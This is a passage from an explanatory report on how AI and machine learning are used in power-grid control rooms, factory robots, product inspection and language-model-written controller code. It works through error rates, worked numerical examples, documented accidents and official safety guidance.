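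ERCOT is also developing a tool to find incorrect data in the software that decides how much each generator should produce. Such data caused most of its pricing anomalies, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months under the current fixed rules. This is a good argument for machine learning, because the existing software also makes costly mistakes. Most other uses ERCOT lists, including faster grid studies and language models that recommend load shedding, are only possibilities.

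PJM, the coordinator that phoned FirstEnergy in 2003, has tried several uses of AI and dropped some of them. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids very well in places. PJM abandoned it because nobody had time to maintain it. Another model read outage tickets to predict when new equipment would be connected, but the text needed too much preparation, so PJM left the job to people. A mistake in that job could be serious, since one line with the wrong status was enough to disrupt MISO's state estimator in 2003.

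Language models are a more recent addition. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that the California ISO, which operates most of the state's grid, uses them to review outage requests. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, has built an assistant that explains alarms and has opened it for anyone to test (EPRI, 2026).

| Use | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
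| Forecasts of battery charge and large customers' demand | In service | ERCOT |
| Review of planned outages | In service | California ISO |
| Search of operating manuals | Pilot | PJM |
| Explanation of alarms | Open for testing | EPRI |
| Faster screening of possible failures | Proposed | ERCOT |
| Plans for load shedding | Tested, not in service | PJM |

### From a forecast to disconnected customers

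Grid operators use the next day's demand forecast to decide which power stations to start, and a large steam plant can take many hours to start. On the day itself, software adjusts the output of the stations that are running, but it can't use a station that is still cold.

Suppose the forecast for the evening peak is 50,000 MW and the operator arranges another 2,000 MW of reserve, but demand reaches 53,000 MW. The missing power is

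53,000 − 50,000 − 2,000 = 1,000 MW.

If nobody fills the gap between supply and demand, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. The operator can import power, start more generators or disconnect customers. Imports require spare power in neighbouring grids and free capacity on the connecting lines. Some gas turbines can start within half an hour. If the gap is 1,000 MW and the operator finds 400 MW of imports and 350 MW from turbines, it has to disconnect customers who are using the remaining 250 MW. That is about 125,000 homes if each uses 2 kilowatts.

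An operator who discovers the error in the morning can probably avoid disconnecting any customers, but would have far fewer options if they discovered the same error ten minutes before the peak.

A smaller error can leave the grid vulnerable without anyone noticing. If demand reaches 52,000 MW, every customer still has power, but the reserve is gone. The grid no longer meets the N-1 rule, and if a 1,200 MW power station trips, the operator has nothing to replace it.

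Forecasts can also be too high. Walter and colleagues report that the pandemic reduced weekday peak demand on PJM's grid by 10.4 per cent on average between March and May 2020. A model trained on earlier years that predicted 50,000 MW would have been about 5,200 MW too high. The main effect is usually money wasted on unneeded generation, though lightly loaded lines also raise the voltage, as they did in Spain. The drop in demand was sudden and had a known cause, but Walter and colleagues warn that a model can also get worse gradually, which makes it hard to decide when to retrain it or return to a backup.

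### Why average accuracy can mislead

A forecast can be very accurate on average and still fail when it matters. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for the regional reliability body Texas RE, Dziho (2026) demonstrated a simple model of ERCOT's hourly demand. Its average error was 480 MW, on a grid with peaks of 70,000 to 85,000 MW. Its root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 670 MW.

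A bell curve with that spread may understate the risk of large errors. It implies that demand would exceed the forecast by 3,000 MW in one hour out of about 265,000, or once in 30 years. Dziho built this model for teaching, without weather data or a list of holidays. It could be wrong for many hours in a row during a cold snap, and those errors would barely affect an average over two years of mostly ordinary weather.

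Errors also matter more when they occur together. Suppose a grid has five regions, each with a typical forecast error (standard deviation) of 300 MW. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the typical error for the whole grid is

√5 × 300 ≈ 671 MW.

If all five regions make the same error at the same time, it is 5 × 300 = 1,500 MW.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
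| Typical error in each region | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| Typical error for the whole grid | 671 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Chance that a 2,000 MW reserve is too small | 0.14% | 9% |
| Hours a year with too little reserve | about 13 | about 800 |

A company that compared only the regional averages would see no difference between these two grids, but the second runs short about 60 times as often. Real grids fall between the two and move closer to the second in extreme weather.

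Many forecasts depend on the same weather forecast, so they can all be wrong at once. If a cold front arrives early, demand exceeds the forecast in every affected region, and the wind forecast may be wrong too. In the earlier example, 1,500 MW less wind power than expected would raise the shortage from 1,000 to 2,500 MW, and neighbours in the same cold weather might have no power to export.

ERCOT's tools average the results of seven kinds of model. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, but not when all seven receive the same wrong temperature or lack training data from comparable conditions. ERCOT sensibly adds a separate neural network for some extreme weather, but that network also has few extreme days to learn from.

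### Forecast errors in two winter emergencies

During a severe winter storm in Texas in February 2021, electricity demand reached about 69,000 MW. ERCOT's seasonal assessment had forecast a typical winter peak of about 57,700 MW and an extreme one of about 67,200 MW. ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect customers, which cut demand by as much as 20,000 MW.

The low planning figures were only a small part of the cause, because frozen equipment and a gas shortage shut down far more generation than the roughly 2,000 MW by which demand exceeded the extreme scenario. Both planning figures were scenarios that ERCOT published before the winter, not forecasts of the storm, so the storm can't be counted as a failure of machine learning. It does show that a typical winter peak is of little help in planning for an unusual winter.

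During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, demand on the grid run by PJM exceeded the day-ahead forecast by several thousand megawatts. PJM took emergency measures, including calling on customers who are paid to reduce their use. Machine learning probably contributed to the forecast error, since PJM has long used neural networks in its short-term forecasts and few earlier days had combined such a rapid fall in temperature with a holiday weekend. But power station failures were a larger problem than the forecast, and PJM did not have to impose power cuts on customers.

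Older forecasting methods also rely on past weather, so neither case is a reason to return to them. A better response is to hold more reserve when the forecast is uncertain. ERCOT's list of possible projects includes a model that would warn operators when the weather brings a high risk of forecast error. Such a warning might be more useful than a small improvement in average accuracy.

### Screening possible failures

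FirstEnergy's staff had contingency analysis in 2003 but did not consult it. This analysis takes much longer for combinations of failures than for single ones, and calculating the cheapest safe output for each generator is also slow. ERCOT has to limit how many such cases it studies in real time, and suggests that machine learning could allow it to study more.

A learned screen would quickly estimate which cases look dangerous and pass those to the full calculation. Dziho's talk included a small example of this kind of classification, in which a model identified points at risk of abnormal voltage in a test network. It classified 38 of 45 points correctly (84 per cent), raising two false alarms and missing five of the 21 points at risk. The model was given a single snapshot of the network and no failures, so these figures are not a reliable guide to how a real tool would perform.

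Accuracy is the wrong measure for a tool that screens possible grid failures. If an operator has 1,000 possible failures to check and ten are dangerous, a tool that labels every case safe would be 99 per cent accurate but miss all ten. A tool with the error rates in Dziho's example would send about 90 cases to the full calculation, including seven or eight of the dangerous ones. This would save 91 per cent of the work but leave two or three dangerous failures unexamined.

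The operator should set the screen to flag many more cases, even if most are harmless, because a false alarm uses only a little computing time, whereas nobody studies a case the screen misses. The operator should also keep running the full calculation on the failures it already covers, and use the screen only to choose additional ones. Even an imperfect screen would then improve on present practice, because nobody would otherwise study those extra cases.

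### Advice on switching and load shedding

Operators need the most help when several things have failed together. During a storm in 2022, PJM told AEP to disconnect customers in advance because of the risk of a cascade. After sixteen transmission outages, operators had to guard against ten possible further failures and stay within several limits at once, but PJM's tools and procedures were designed mainly for one failure and one limit. PJM's researchers have since developed a method that calculates how much load to shed for all the limits together and uses machine learning to propose which local circuits to disconnect. The method passed their tests, but PJM staff suggested in internal discussions that an operator would still have to verify each plan before issuing it.

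Switching can sometimes relieve an overload without disconnecting anyone. An operator can open a line, or rearrange the connections inside a substation, so that the current takes a different path. But a substation with ten connections and two busbars (the metal bars that join them) has 2⁹ = 512 ways to divide the connections between the bars. Ten such substations have about 10²⁷ combinations, too many for an operator or a conventional program to test one by one.

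The French grid operator RTE began the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to find out whether machine-learning agents could run a power grid. Competitors submit software that controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps over periods of several days. The agent can disconnect and reconnect lines, rearrange substations and change the output of generators. Later rounds added batteries. If a line stays overloaded for several steps, it trips. The run ends in a blackout when the grid can no longer supply all its customers.

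The 2020 scoring gave an agent −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing as well as a controller that took no action, 80 for completing every scenario, and up to 100 if it also reduced the energy lost in the lines. The winner scored just under 60 in the track where an opponent disconnected lines, and about 25 in the track where the share of renewable energy changed.

An agent that completed seven of ten scenarios and did no better than inaction in the other three would score 56, close to the winning score in the first track, so the scores should not be read as survival rates. That is impressive for a research competition, but no operator would accept a tool that blacked out the grid in three weeks out of ten. The lower winning score in the second track suggests that a changing mix of generation was hard for the agents, though the two tracks also used different grids.

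*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that combined a learned model with a search through possible actions and won that year's competition. In tests, rearranging the grid cut the average change generators had to make to their output by 60 per cent. Such changes are expensive, so a grid company could save a lot of money even if an operator had to approve every action.

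A real grid's layout also changes whenever a line is out for repair. In *Generalizable Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova tested models on network layouts that were missing from their training data. Models that represented the connections between lines and substations performed better on these layouts than ordinary neural networks. The result does not extend to every kind of unfamiliar event. All the models learned from a simulator, so a fault that the simulator leaves out, such as a relay responding to a heavy load as if it were a short circuit, is unfamiliar to them.

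Most of the competitions scored agents that acted alone, whereas a control room would use them as advisers. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), by Marot, Donnot and colleagues, describes a round closer to this, in which agents had to warn the operator in advance when they had little confidence in their actions. Each warning used up part of a budget that represented the operator's limited attention, so an agent could not score well by warning all the time.

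Testing this skill is useful because an agent that signals uncertainty early gives a person time to take over. But the simulation represented the operator only as a number, so the score could not measure whether a person would understand the warning, or would follow a confident but wrong recommendation, as most of Ung's participants did.

### Language-model assistants

The California ISO's system is the most advanced language-model application these organisations describe. As reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, the ISO receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Staff spend about 40 hours on each day's outages. Every night, the software analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, compares them with past outages and flags anomalies. Staff see the evidence and make the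 final decision. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which built the software with the ISO.

The benefit is plausible. Forty hours for 700 requests is less than three and a half minutes each, and a tired reviewer could easily overlook a conflict. The three-line city from the account of the 2003 blackout illustrates such a conflict. When the city draws 900 MW, it can safely lose any one line. If the reviewer approves maintenance on one, the other two carry 450 MW each, within their 500 MW limit. But if either then trips, the last line has to carry all 900 MW.

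Khuhro reports how fast the software works but not how many conflicts it misses. If seven of the 700 requests each night contained a serious conflict and the software caught 95 per cent of those conflicts, it would miss about one every three nights. A reviewer can catch a missed conflict only by examining requests the software did not flag, but the software saves time partly by letting reviewers examine fewer of those. When an audience member asked how to test for missed events, the speakers recommended comparing the AI with conventional methods and treated human review as a second line of defence. The ISO could measure that defence by adding requests with known conflicts and counting how many of those conflicts its reviewers find.

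EPRI's alarm assistant answers questions in plain English and shows a table and a diagram next to its explanation. Its developers keep the grid data separate from the language model and claim this design eliminates hallucinations, or invented facts. The design may well prevent invented alarms, but it is less likely to prevent every wrong answer, because a model can also misinterpret the question. At the panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said that language models invent categories of grid data and sometimes write queries in the wrong language.

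If the assistant searched the wrong substation or hour, it could return an empty table. The table would be accurate for that search, but an operator could take it to mean that all was well, much as FirstEnergy's operators did when their alarms were silent. The mistake would be easier to notice if the assistant showed the exact place and period it searched and the time of the latest data. Such mistakes matter more since EPRI added basic suggested actions in 2026, because the assistant now advises operators as well as informing them.

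Using AI to search documents seems safer. PJM tested a chatbot on its public manuals and market rules for several months and found that it was imperfect but could save staff a lot of time. *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024), from ISON, an international group of system operators, also describes assistants for company policies and desk procedures, and lists automated decision support as being at the research planning stage. A document search can still affect the grid if an operator asks for a line's emergency limit and gets an outdated one. In a case that did not involve AI, FirstEnergy and its neighbours disagreed about the limit of the Sammis-Star line.

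Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, propose models that would link alarms to possible actions and improve state estimation where measurements are missing. Better estimates could show operators parts of the grid that they now can't see, but a model that fills gaps with values typical of the past could make a damaged grid look normal. Operators would need to see which values are measured and which are estimated. Choi and colleagues call for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight before such tools are used in critical infrastructure.

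### The reliability corporation's position

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grids of the United States and much of Canada. In November 2024, it published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. The paper is informational, and companies don't have to follow it.

NERC has since given more attention to AI as a consumer of electricity than as a tool for operators. Its *2025 ERO Reliability Risk Priorities Report* lists five main risks: changes in the grid, extreme events, dependence on other infrastructure, security and energy policy. AI is not among them, but AI governance appears among the additional risks that survey respondents suggested, alongside concerns such as cloud service disruptions.

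In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert about computing facilities connected to the grid. According to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, NERC had seen large customers cut their demand and cause power oscillations within seconds. That leaves operators little or no time to respond. Grid companies must carry out seven actions and had until 3 August to report back.

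This order of priorities is reasonable because NERC has already observed sudden changes in demand from computing facilities, while no known blackout has resulted from a wrong recommendation by a control-room AI. But the two problems overlap. If a data centre disconnects within seconds, even an excellent hourly forecast becomes wrong, and the operator has to rely on reserves and automatic protection.

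Texas RE, another regional body, rates AI as a moderate risk. Its concerns include algorithmic errors, poor data and growing demand. Dziho recommends that people review what an AI proposes and that companies fit AI into NERC's existing rules. ERCOT lists those rules' limits on cloud computing among the barriers to machine learning, and says definitions in the security standards may have to change.

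## Factory robots, product inspection and controller code

The delay between an error and the harm it causes varies more in factories than in power grids. A robot arm can crush someone less than a second after a sensor wrongly triggers it. An inspection system can pass cracked parts for weeks before a customer finds one. A mistake in a machine's control program can have no effect for years, until the machine enters a state that nobody tested.

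### The death at the pepper-packing plant

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check the robot's sensor. Dawn's *Industrial robot kills one in South Korea* (2023), citing the news agency Yonhap and the police, reported that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified him as a box. The story spread as an example of a robot mistaking a person for an object.

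Police gave a different account two days after the death. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police station says the machine was not an advanced AI robot and only put boxes on pallets. A second officer says it was "clearly not" a case of a robot confusing a human with a box. Security footage showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which probably triggered the machine.

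If so, the sensor's reading was correct, because there was a box. A simple sensor, such as a light beam, detects only that something is at the pick-up point, and the controller then runs the same movement every time. No part of such a machine classifies objects as people or boxes, so learned perception was probably not involved.

More importantly, the arm had power and could start on its own while a person stood within its reach, so any trigger could have killed him, whether the sensor reading was true or false. Kim Tong-hyung of the Associated Press, in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, reported that early evidence pointed to human error more than to a machine fault. But checking a sensor often requires someone to stand close to it with the power on, and people can be expected to hold boxes near a sensor that detects boxes. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man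 to death* reported that sensor problems had already delayed the test by two days, though its dates don't fit the police account. Police were still investigating whether the machine was unsafe, so these early statements don't settle who was at fault.

The victim had almost no time to react, because an arm moving at one metre a second covers half a metre in half a second. Robots usually have a slow mode for work inside their reach, commonly limited to 250 millimetres a second. At that speed, the same movement would have taken two seconds. In slow mode, the arm also moves only while a person holds down a switch.

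### Other deaths during maintenance

A better-documented death occurred in the same county in September 2026, at a food factory owned by Ottogi SF. Two workers entered the area around a palletising robot to check a fault that had appeared during a loading test. According to the Segye Ilbo article *오뚜기 자회사 공장서 40대 근로자 압착사*, one of them left, thought the other had left too, and restarted the machine. His colleague was still tidying products on the pallet. The robot crushed his upper body, and he died four days later.

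This robot did have some form of perception. *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026) says that it recognises products before pressing and packing them, but does not say whether it used a learned model. On the reported sequence of events, using one would have made no difference, because a person gave the command to restart.

The standard safeguard against this mistake is lockout, in which each worker who enters puts a personal padlock on the machine's power switch and keeps the key. If both men had done so, the first could have removed only his own lock, and the reset button would have had no effect until the second man came out. Choi Hyuk-gyu (2026) of the broadcaster KNN reports in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고* that the labour ministry found nobody had applied lockout. The man who died normally drove a forklift and had no role in maintaining robots. The ministry and the police were still investigating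 at the end of September.

Lockout doesn't protect workers during a test that needs the machine to run. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 case in which a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell, left, and asked the operator to restart the robots so he could see whether the problem was fixed. He watched two full cycles without incident. During the third he went back in, and an arm struck his head. He could tell from the first two cycles that the sensor worked, but not whether it was safe to enter the cell.

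Companies can also bypass their own safeguards. Ronald Adams, a mechanic, died in April 2025 at a Stellantis engine factory in Michigan when a robot arm pinned him to a conveyor while he was working on a machine that washes engine parts. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, drawing on court documents obtained by the Detroit News, reports that his family's lawsuit alleges somebody had used a special key to bypass a safety mechanism electronically, which let him work on the washer while the robot next to it could still move. The washer's supplier replied that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had followed safe procedures. Two days before Adams died, a worker had reported that the robot system moved while in a trial mode. A judge has refused to dismiss the case, but no court has yet ruled on these claims.

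None of these deaths is known to have involved an AI error, and the pattern is much older than learned perception. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes two workers who died in the 1980s after climbing past a fence or rail instead of opening its gate, which would have cut the robot's power.

AI could still add a new way to fail if companies used it to replace a fence with a switch on its gate, because the switch doesn't have to recognise anyone. Suppose a camera system is meant to stop a robot when it sees a person, and it recognises people 999 times in 1,000. If workers enter the cell ten times a day on 300 days a year, the system will miss someone three times a year on average. Misses would also be more likely when a worker is crouching, half hidden or carrying a box, as workers often are during maintenance.

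### When most rejected parts are good

An error in automated inspection takes much longer to cause harm. A camera photographs each part and a model estimates whether it is defective. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts, 100 of them defective. The system detects 95 per cent of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the good ones.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
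| Good parts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All parts | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Of the 293 rejected parts, 95, or 32 per cent, are defective. The system rejects only a small share of good parts, but good parts are so common that most rejections are wrong. If the factory improves and only 10 parts in 10,000 are defective, the same system rejects nine or ten defective parts and 200 good ones, so fewer than one rejection in 20 is correct.

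Throwing away 198 good parts is expensive, so factories often have a worker check the rejects. In this example, the worker finds two good parts for every bad one, which makes it easy to dismiss a hairline crack as another false alarm. If the worker returns 90 per cent of the good rejects to the line, the factory saves 178 parts. If the worker also returns 10 per cent of the defective ones, the number of defective parts leaving the factory rises by 9.5 on average, from 5 to 14.5.

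Making the camera more sensitive can therefore increase the number of defects shipped. Suppose a new setting detects 98 per cent of defects but rejects 6 per cent of good parts. The camera now misses two defects, but it sends the worker 692 parts, six out of seven of them good. If this raises the share of defective rejects that the worker returns from 10 to 15 per cent, the factory ships 2 + 14.7 = 16.7 defects, more than before.

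### The Siemens experiment

How often inspectors overrule a correct AI depends partly on what it shows them. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested this in 2021 with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The workers had almost 14 years of experience on average, and each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as missing or wrong components.

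All participants saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers told them that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas where the board differed from a faultless one. Both groups saw the same scores. The average numbers of errors below are calculated from the published rates.

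| | AI alone | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards missed, out of 28 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected, out of 172 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the rates for good and defective boards) | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone. They corrected 86 per cent of its five mistakes but overruled 6.5 per cent of its 195 correct judgments, or nearly 13 boards per worker. Workers with the heatmap overruled 1.4 per cent. The heatmap therefore helped mostly by stopping workers from rejecting correct judgments. Both groups took about five seconds a board.

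The experiment used real workers, boards and time limits, which makes it much stronger evidence than a laboratory test with students. But 14 per cent of the boards were defective, far more than the workers would normally see. Senoner and colleagues reasonably argue that this hardly affects the comparison, because both groups saw the same images. It does, however, affect how much reason workers had to distrust the AI when it flagged a board. The AI flagged 29 boards and was right about 26 of them. On a line where 1 per cent of boards are defective, only about 35 per cent of the same AI's flags would be correct, so workers might overrule it far more often.

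No group worked without AI, so the results can't show whether the score alone helped or hurt. The researchers excluded two of the original 56 participants for approving every board. The findings held when they put excluded participants back, but a factory also has to guard against inspectors who approve everything.

Explanations may help people confirm a right answer more than they help them catch a wrong one. In the same paper, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent, but those who had it overruled only 50.8 per cent of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 per cent of those who saw just the score. A coloured patch in the wrong place can make an error look correct and strengthen automation bias. A missing capacitor is easier to verify because the worker can compare the spot with the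 picture of a good board.

### Defects that have left the factory

In the example of 10,000 parts, the five missed defects are among the 9,707 parts that passed. To get them back, the manufacturer has to recall all 9,707, which is about 1,940 good parts for each defective one. By then, a defective part may already have failed in use and injured someone.

Inspecting the returned parts with the same camera may not find the defects either. A second inspection would catch 95 per cent of the five if the misses were random, but the camera will pass all five again if it missed them because the crack was on the underside.

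The longer the problem goes undiscovered, the larger the recall. Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changes in lighting as causes of wrong predictions. Suppose a lamp ages and the share of defects detected falls from 95 to 60 per cent. The factory now ships 40 defective parts for every 10,000 it makes, eight times as many as before. But rejects fall from 293 to 258, which looks like an improvement in quality. If the factory makes 10,000 parts a day and a customer complains after 30 days, it has by then shipped about 292,000 parts, 1,200 of them defective.

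A factory can limit this by sending parts with known defects through the system every day. If it sends ten parts and sets an alarm for three or more misses, the alarm would sound on 83 per cent of days at the lower detection rate, but on only about 1 per cent of days if the camera is working properly. The company would then usually have to recall a day or two of production instead of a month's. The test only shows whether the system can detect the kinds of defect included in the ten parts.

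### How a faulty control program passes its tests

A language model that writes the program for a machine can also cause a physical error, even if the model isn't connected to any equipment. Most industrial machines use a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats a short cycle called a scan. In each scan it reads the sensors, runs its program and updates the outputs that drive motors and valves. Engineers often write these programs in a language called Structured Text, which language models can now produce from a plain-English description.

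A compiler translates the program into a form the controller can run. It checks grammar and data types, but not whether the program makes the machine do what it is supposed to do. Suppose a saw must run only if an operator has pressed start and the guard is closed. If the program leaves out the guard interlock, it still compiles, and the saw will work correctly when an engineer tests the start and stop buttons with the guard closed. The error may go unnoticed until someone presses start with the guard open and the saw runs.

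Testing every state is rarely practical. A controller with 20 on/off inputs has about a million (2²⁰) input combinations, and its behaviour also depends on timers and earlier events. A trial run may also be too short to include a rare dangerous state, as at Yokkaichi.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs that compile still behave wrongly. Eight language models attempted 301 programming tasks, taken mostly from public code, using four generation methods. Test software ran each program alongside a reference program with the same inputs and compared every output after every scan. Of 9,632 attempts, 84 per cent compiled and 72 per cent behaved correctly, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong.

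One of the errors came from the order of four lines in GPT-4o's program for a shift register, a row of four bits in which each bit moves one place along whenever a new one enters. The program copied the new value into the first place, then copied the first place into the second, and so on, so all four bits ended up with the new value.

This mistake might affect conveyors, because factories commonly use shift registers to track the parts on them. In an invented example, a camera marks each defective part with a 1, and a pusher removes whatever is at the fourth position when the fourth bit is 1.

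| Parts moved since the defective part entered | Correct bits | Bits from the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 1111 |
| 1 | 0100 | 0000 |
| 2 | 0010 | 0000 |
| 3 | 0001 | 0000 |

The faulty program fires the pusher immediately and removes a good part. Three parts later, the defective one reaches the pusher unmarked and goes to the customer. If defects are far apart, the number of parts removed equals the number of defects detected, so a supervisor comparing the two totals would find nothing wrong.

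Tests that check outputs only occasionally miss many such errors. Chen and colleagues examined 157 faulty programs that five of the models had written from a simple prompt. Checking only the last scan of each test missed 98 of them, and checking the first, the last and every fifth scan missed 34. In 144 of the 157, the outputs went wrong and later matched the reference again within the same test. In the shift-register test, for example, a reset cleared the wrong outputs.

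### Longer programs and better methods

Errors rose steeply with program length. 87 per cent of attempts behaved correctly when the reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 49 per cent did when it had more than 80. In that longer group, about a third of the programs that compiled were wrong. The longest reference program had 170 lines, while production-line software can have many thousands. Engineers build such software from smaller blocks, so the failure rate may not keep rising, but the blocks also have to work together, which the benchmark did not test.

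These figures may overstate the problem, because the benchmark included old models such as GPT-4o and counted rounding differences as failures, although these explained just three of the 157 cases. Even so, code from GPT-5.5, the best model with a simple prompt, compiled in 97 per cent of tasks but behaved correctly in 84 per cent. The benchmark may also be too lenient, because half the tasks had 15 scans or fewer, so a program could pass and still fail in a state that the test never reached.

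Returning compiler errors to the model helps it fix errors that a compiler can find. One method, adapted from an earlier system called LLM4PLC, raised the share of programs that compiled from 84.9 to 90.5 per cent. The share that behaved correctly stayed almost the same, at 74.4 per cent compared with 74.6, so a company that judged the method only by compilation would have overestimated its benefit.

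Chen and colleagues' own method did better, raising correct behaviour to 83.3 per cent. The model writes a set of tests, then five versions of the program. Software sends each version that does not compile back to the model for one repair, then picks the version that does best in the tests. Most of the gain came from having several versions and repairing them rather than from the tests.

The tests were weak because the same model wrote both the program and the tests from the same description. In a smaller trial on 24 tasks, the correct reference program passed every test in only 75 of 138 usable test sets. When the researchers planted small faults in correct programs, such as a changed comparison, test sets that had passed the correct version caught 73 per cent of the faults. If a model misinterprets "stop when the guard opens" as applying only at start-up, its program and its tests can contain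 the same mistake, so the tests don't catch it. Vyas and Mercangöz had a similar problem when they used a second call to the same model as a validator.

### Mathematical checking and its limits

Formal verification is a stronger check than running a few examples. The software searches mathematically for any sequence of inputs that would break a stated rule, such as "the saw never runs with the guard open". The physics laboratory CERN has used one such tool, PLCverif, in production since 2019, according to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026). A tool like this could find the saw's missing interlock without anyone opening the guard.

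Checking a controller program against written rules finds only violations of those rules. If the engineer forgets to write a rule for the guard, or asks the language model to write the rules as well as the program, the program can pass with the interlock missing.

The check also has to match the real controller. *ESBMC-Arduino* points out that existing verification tools don't model the size of the numbers the target hardware can store or the range of its physical inputs. For example, suppose a program multiplies a pressure reading by 200 and shuts down the machine if the result exceeds 30,000. A 16-bit controller can't store numbers above 32,767, and larger results typically wrap round to negative ones. At a reading of 160, the result is 32,000 and the machine shuts down. At 170, the result should be 34,000, but the controller stores −31,536 and the machine keeps running. A slow rise in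 pressure would trigger the shutdown, but a sudden jump past 163 might not. A tool that modelled larger numbers than the controller can store would pass the program as safe.

Chen and colleagues did not run formal verification on their programs, so their results don't show how many errors it would catch. They did test a reconstruction of *SemaPLC* (2026), a system that delivers a program only after it has passed several checks, including compilation and trial runs. With GPT-4o, the checks accepted 75 programs, six of which (8 per cent) behaved wrongly. That is lower than one in seven, though the comparison is rough. The checks also rejected 42 correct programs. An engineer who sees that many false rejections may start to overrule them, as an inspector might when good circuit boards are rejected.

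An 8 per cent error rate would be far too high for the safety program that shuts a machine down. It matters less for the program that runs the machine in normal use, as long as a separate safety controller cuts the power when the guard opens. But if one model writes both programs from the same description, a single misreading can remove both the interlock and its backup. If an engineer writes the safety program separately and opens the guard during testing, the test will reveal a missing interlock before anyone uses the machine.

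## Official guidance, law and the accident record

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries issued non-binding advice that companies should not let language models make safety decisions in industrial plants. The European Union has passed binding rules for some industrial AI, but in 2026 it postponed the main ones to December 2027 and August 2028. The main US safety rules for chemical plants and the grid contain no requirements specific to AI. The public accident record offers little evidence of how often AI errors cause harm, partly because few rules require anyone to report that AI was in use.

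### The agencies' advice

CISA and its eight partner agencies built their guidance on four principles: understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The guidance advises companies to check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency and one of the partners, summarized this advice as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). The language model in Alhazmi's simulation might not meet that standard, because a short table of fixed rules kept the plant running equally well.

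The agencies' advice on language models is a single sentence in a table of risks. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can invent plausible but false information. OT is operational technology, and safety here means physical safety, not cybersecurity.

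The guidance does not define a safety decision. Tripping a reactor is clearly one, but it is less clear whether the term covers an operator's decision based on a language model's diagnosis. The agencies probably did not mean to rule out such use, since they accept language models as decision-making aids elsewhere in the document. This gap is significant because most of Ung's participants took the wrong action after a wrong diagnosis.

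To deal with model drift, the agencies recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs, setting safe limits in advance, and returning to non-AI control when performance falls below a threshold. They also recommend updating models with new plant data. An update can correct drift, but it also changes the model that controls the plant, so companies should validate the new version in simulation first.

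The agencies warn that operators who depend on AI may lose their manual skills. They want operators trained to check the AI against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Every process that uses AI needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and emergency procedures should cover the AI's failure. Vendors should let customers switch AI features off. If a vendor discovers that its AI can give bad advice, it should tell its customers.

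These measures are sensible, but the agencies attach no numbers to them, so each company has to decide how much drift to tolerate, how often operators should practise and how quickly they must be able to take over. None of the nine agencies regulates process safety. According to a disclaimer, all actions under the document are voluntary, as they are under NERC's white paper.

### What the safety standards require

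Functional-safety standards do set numerical limits. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to chemical plants and similar industries. Neither is itself a law, but regulators in many countries treat them as good practice. A company works out how much a safety function must reduce risk, then assigns the function a safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that rarely has to act, such as a reactor trip, each level limits how often it may fail when needed. The last column of the table applies the rule of three from the discussion of Yokkaichi.

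| Level | Must fail less often than | Tests without a failure needed to show this with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 time in 10 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 time in 100 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 time in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 time in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

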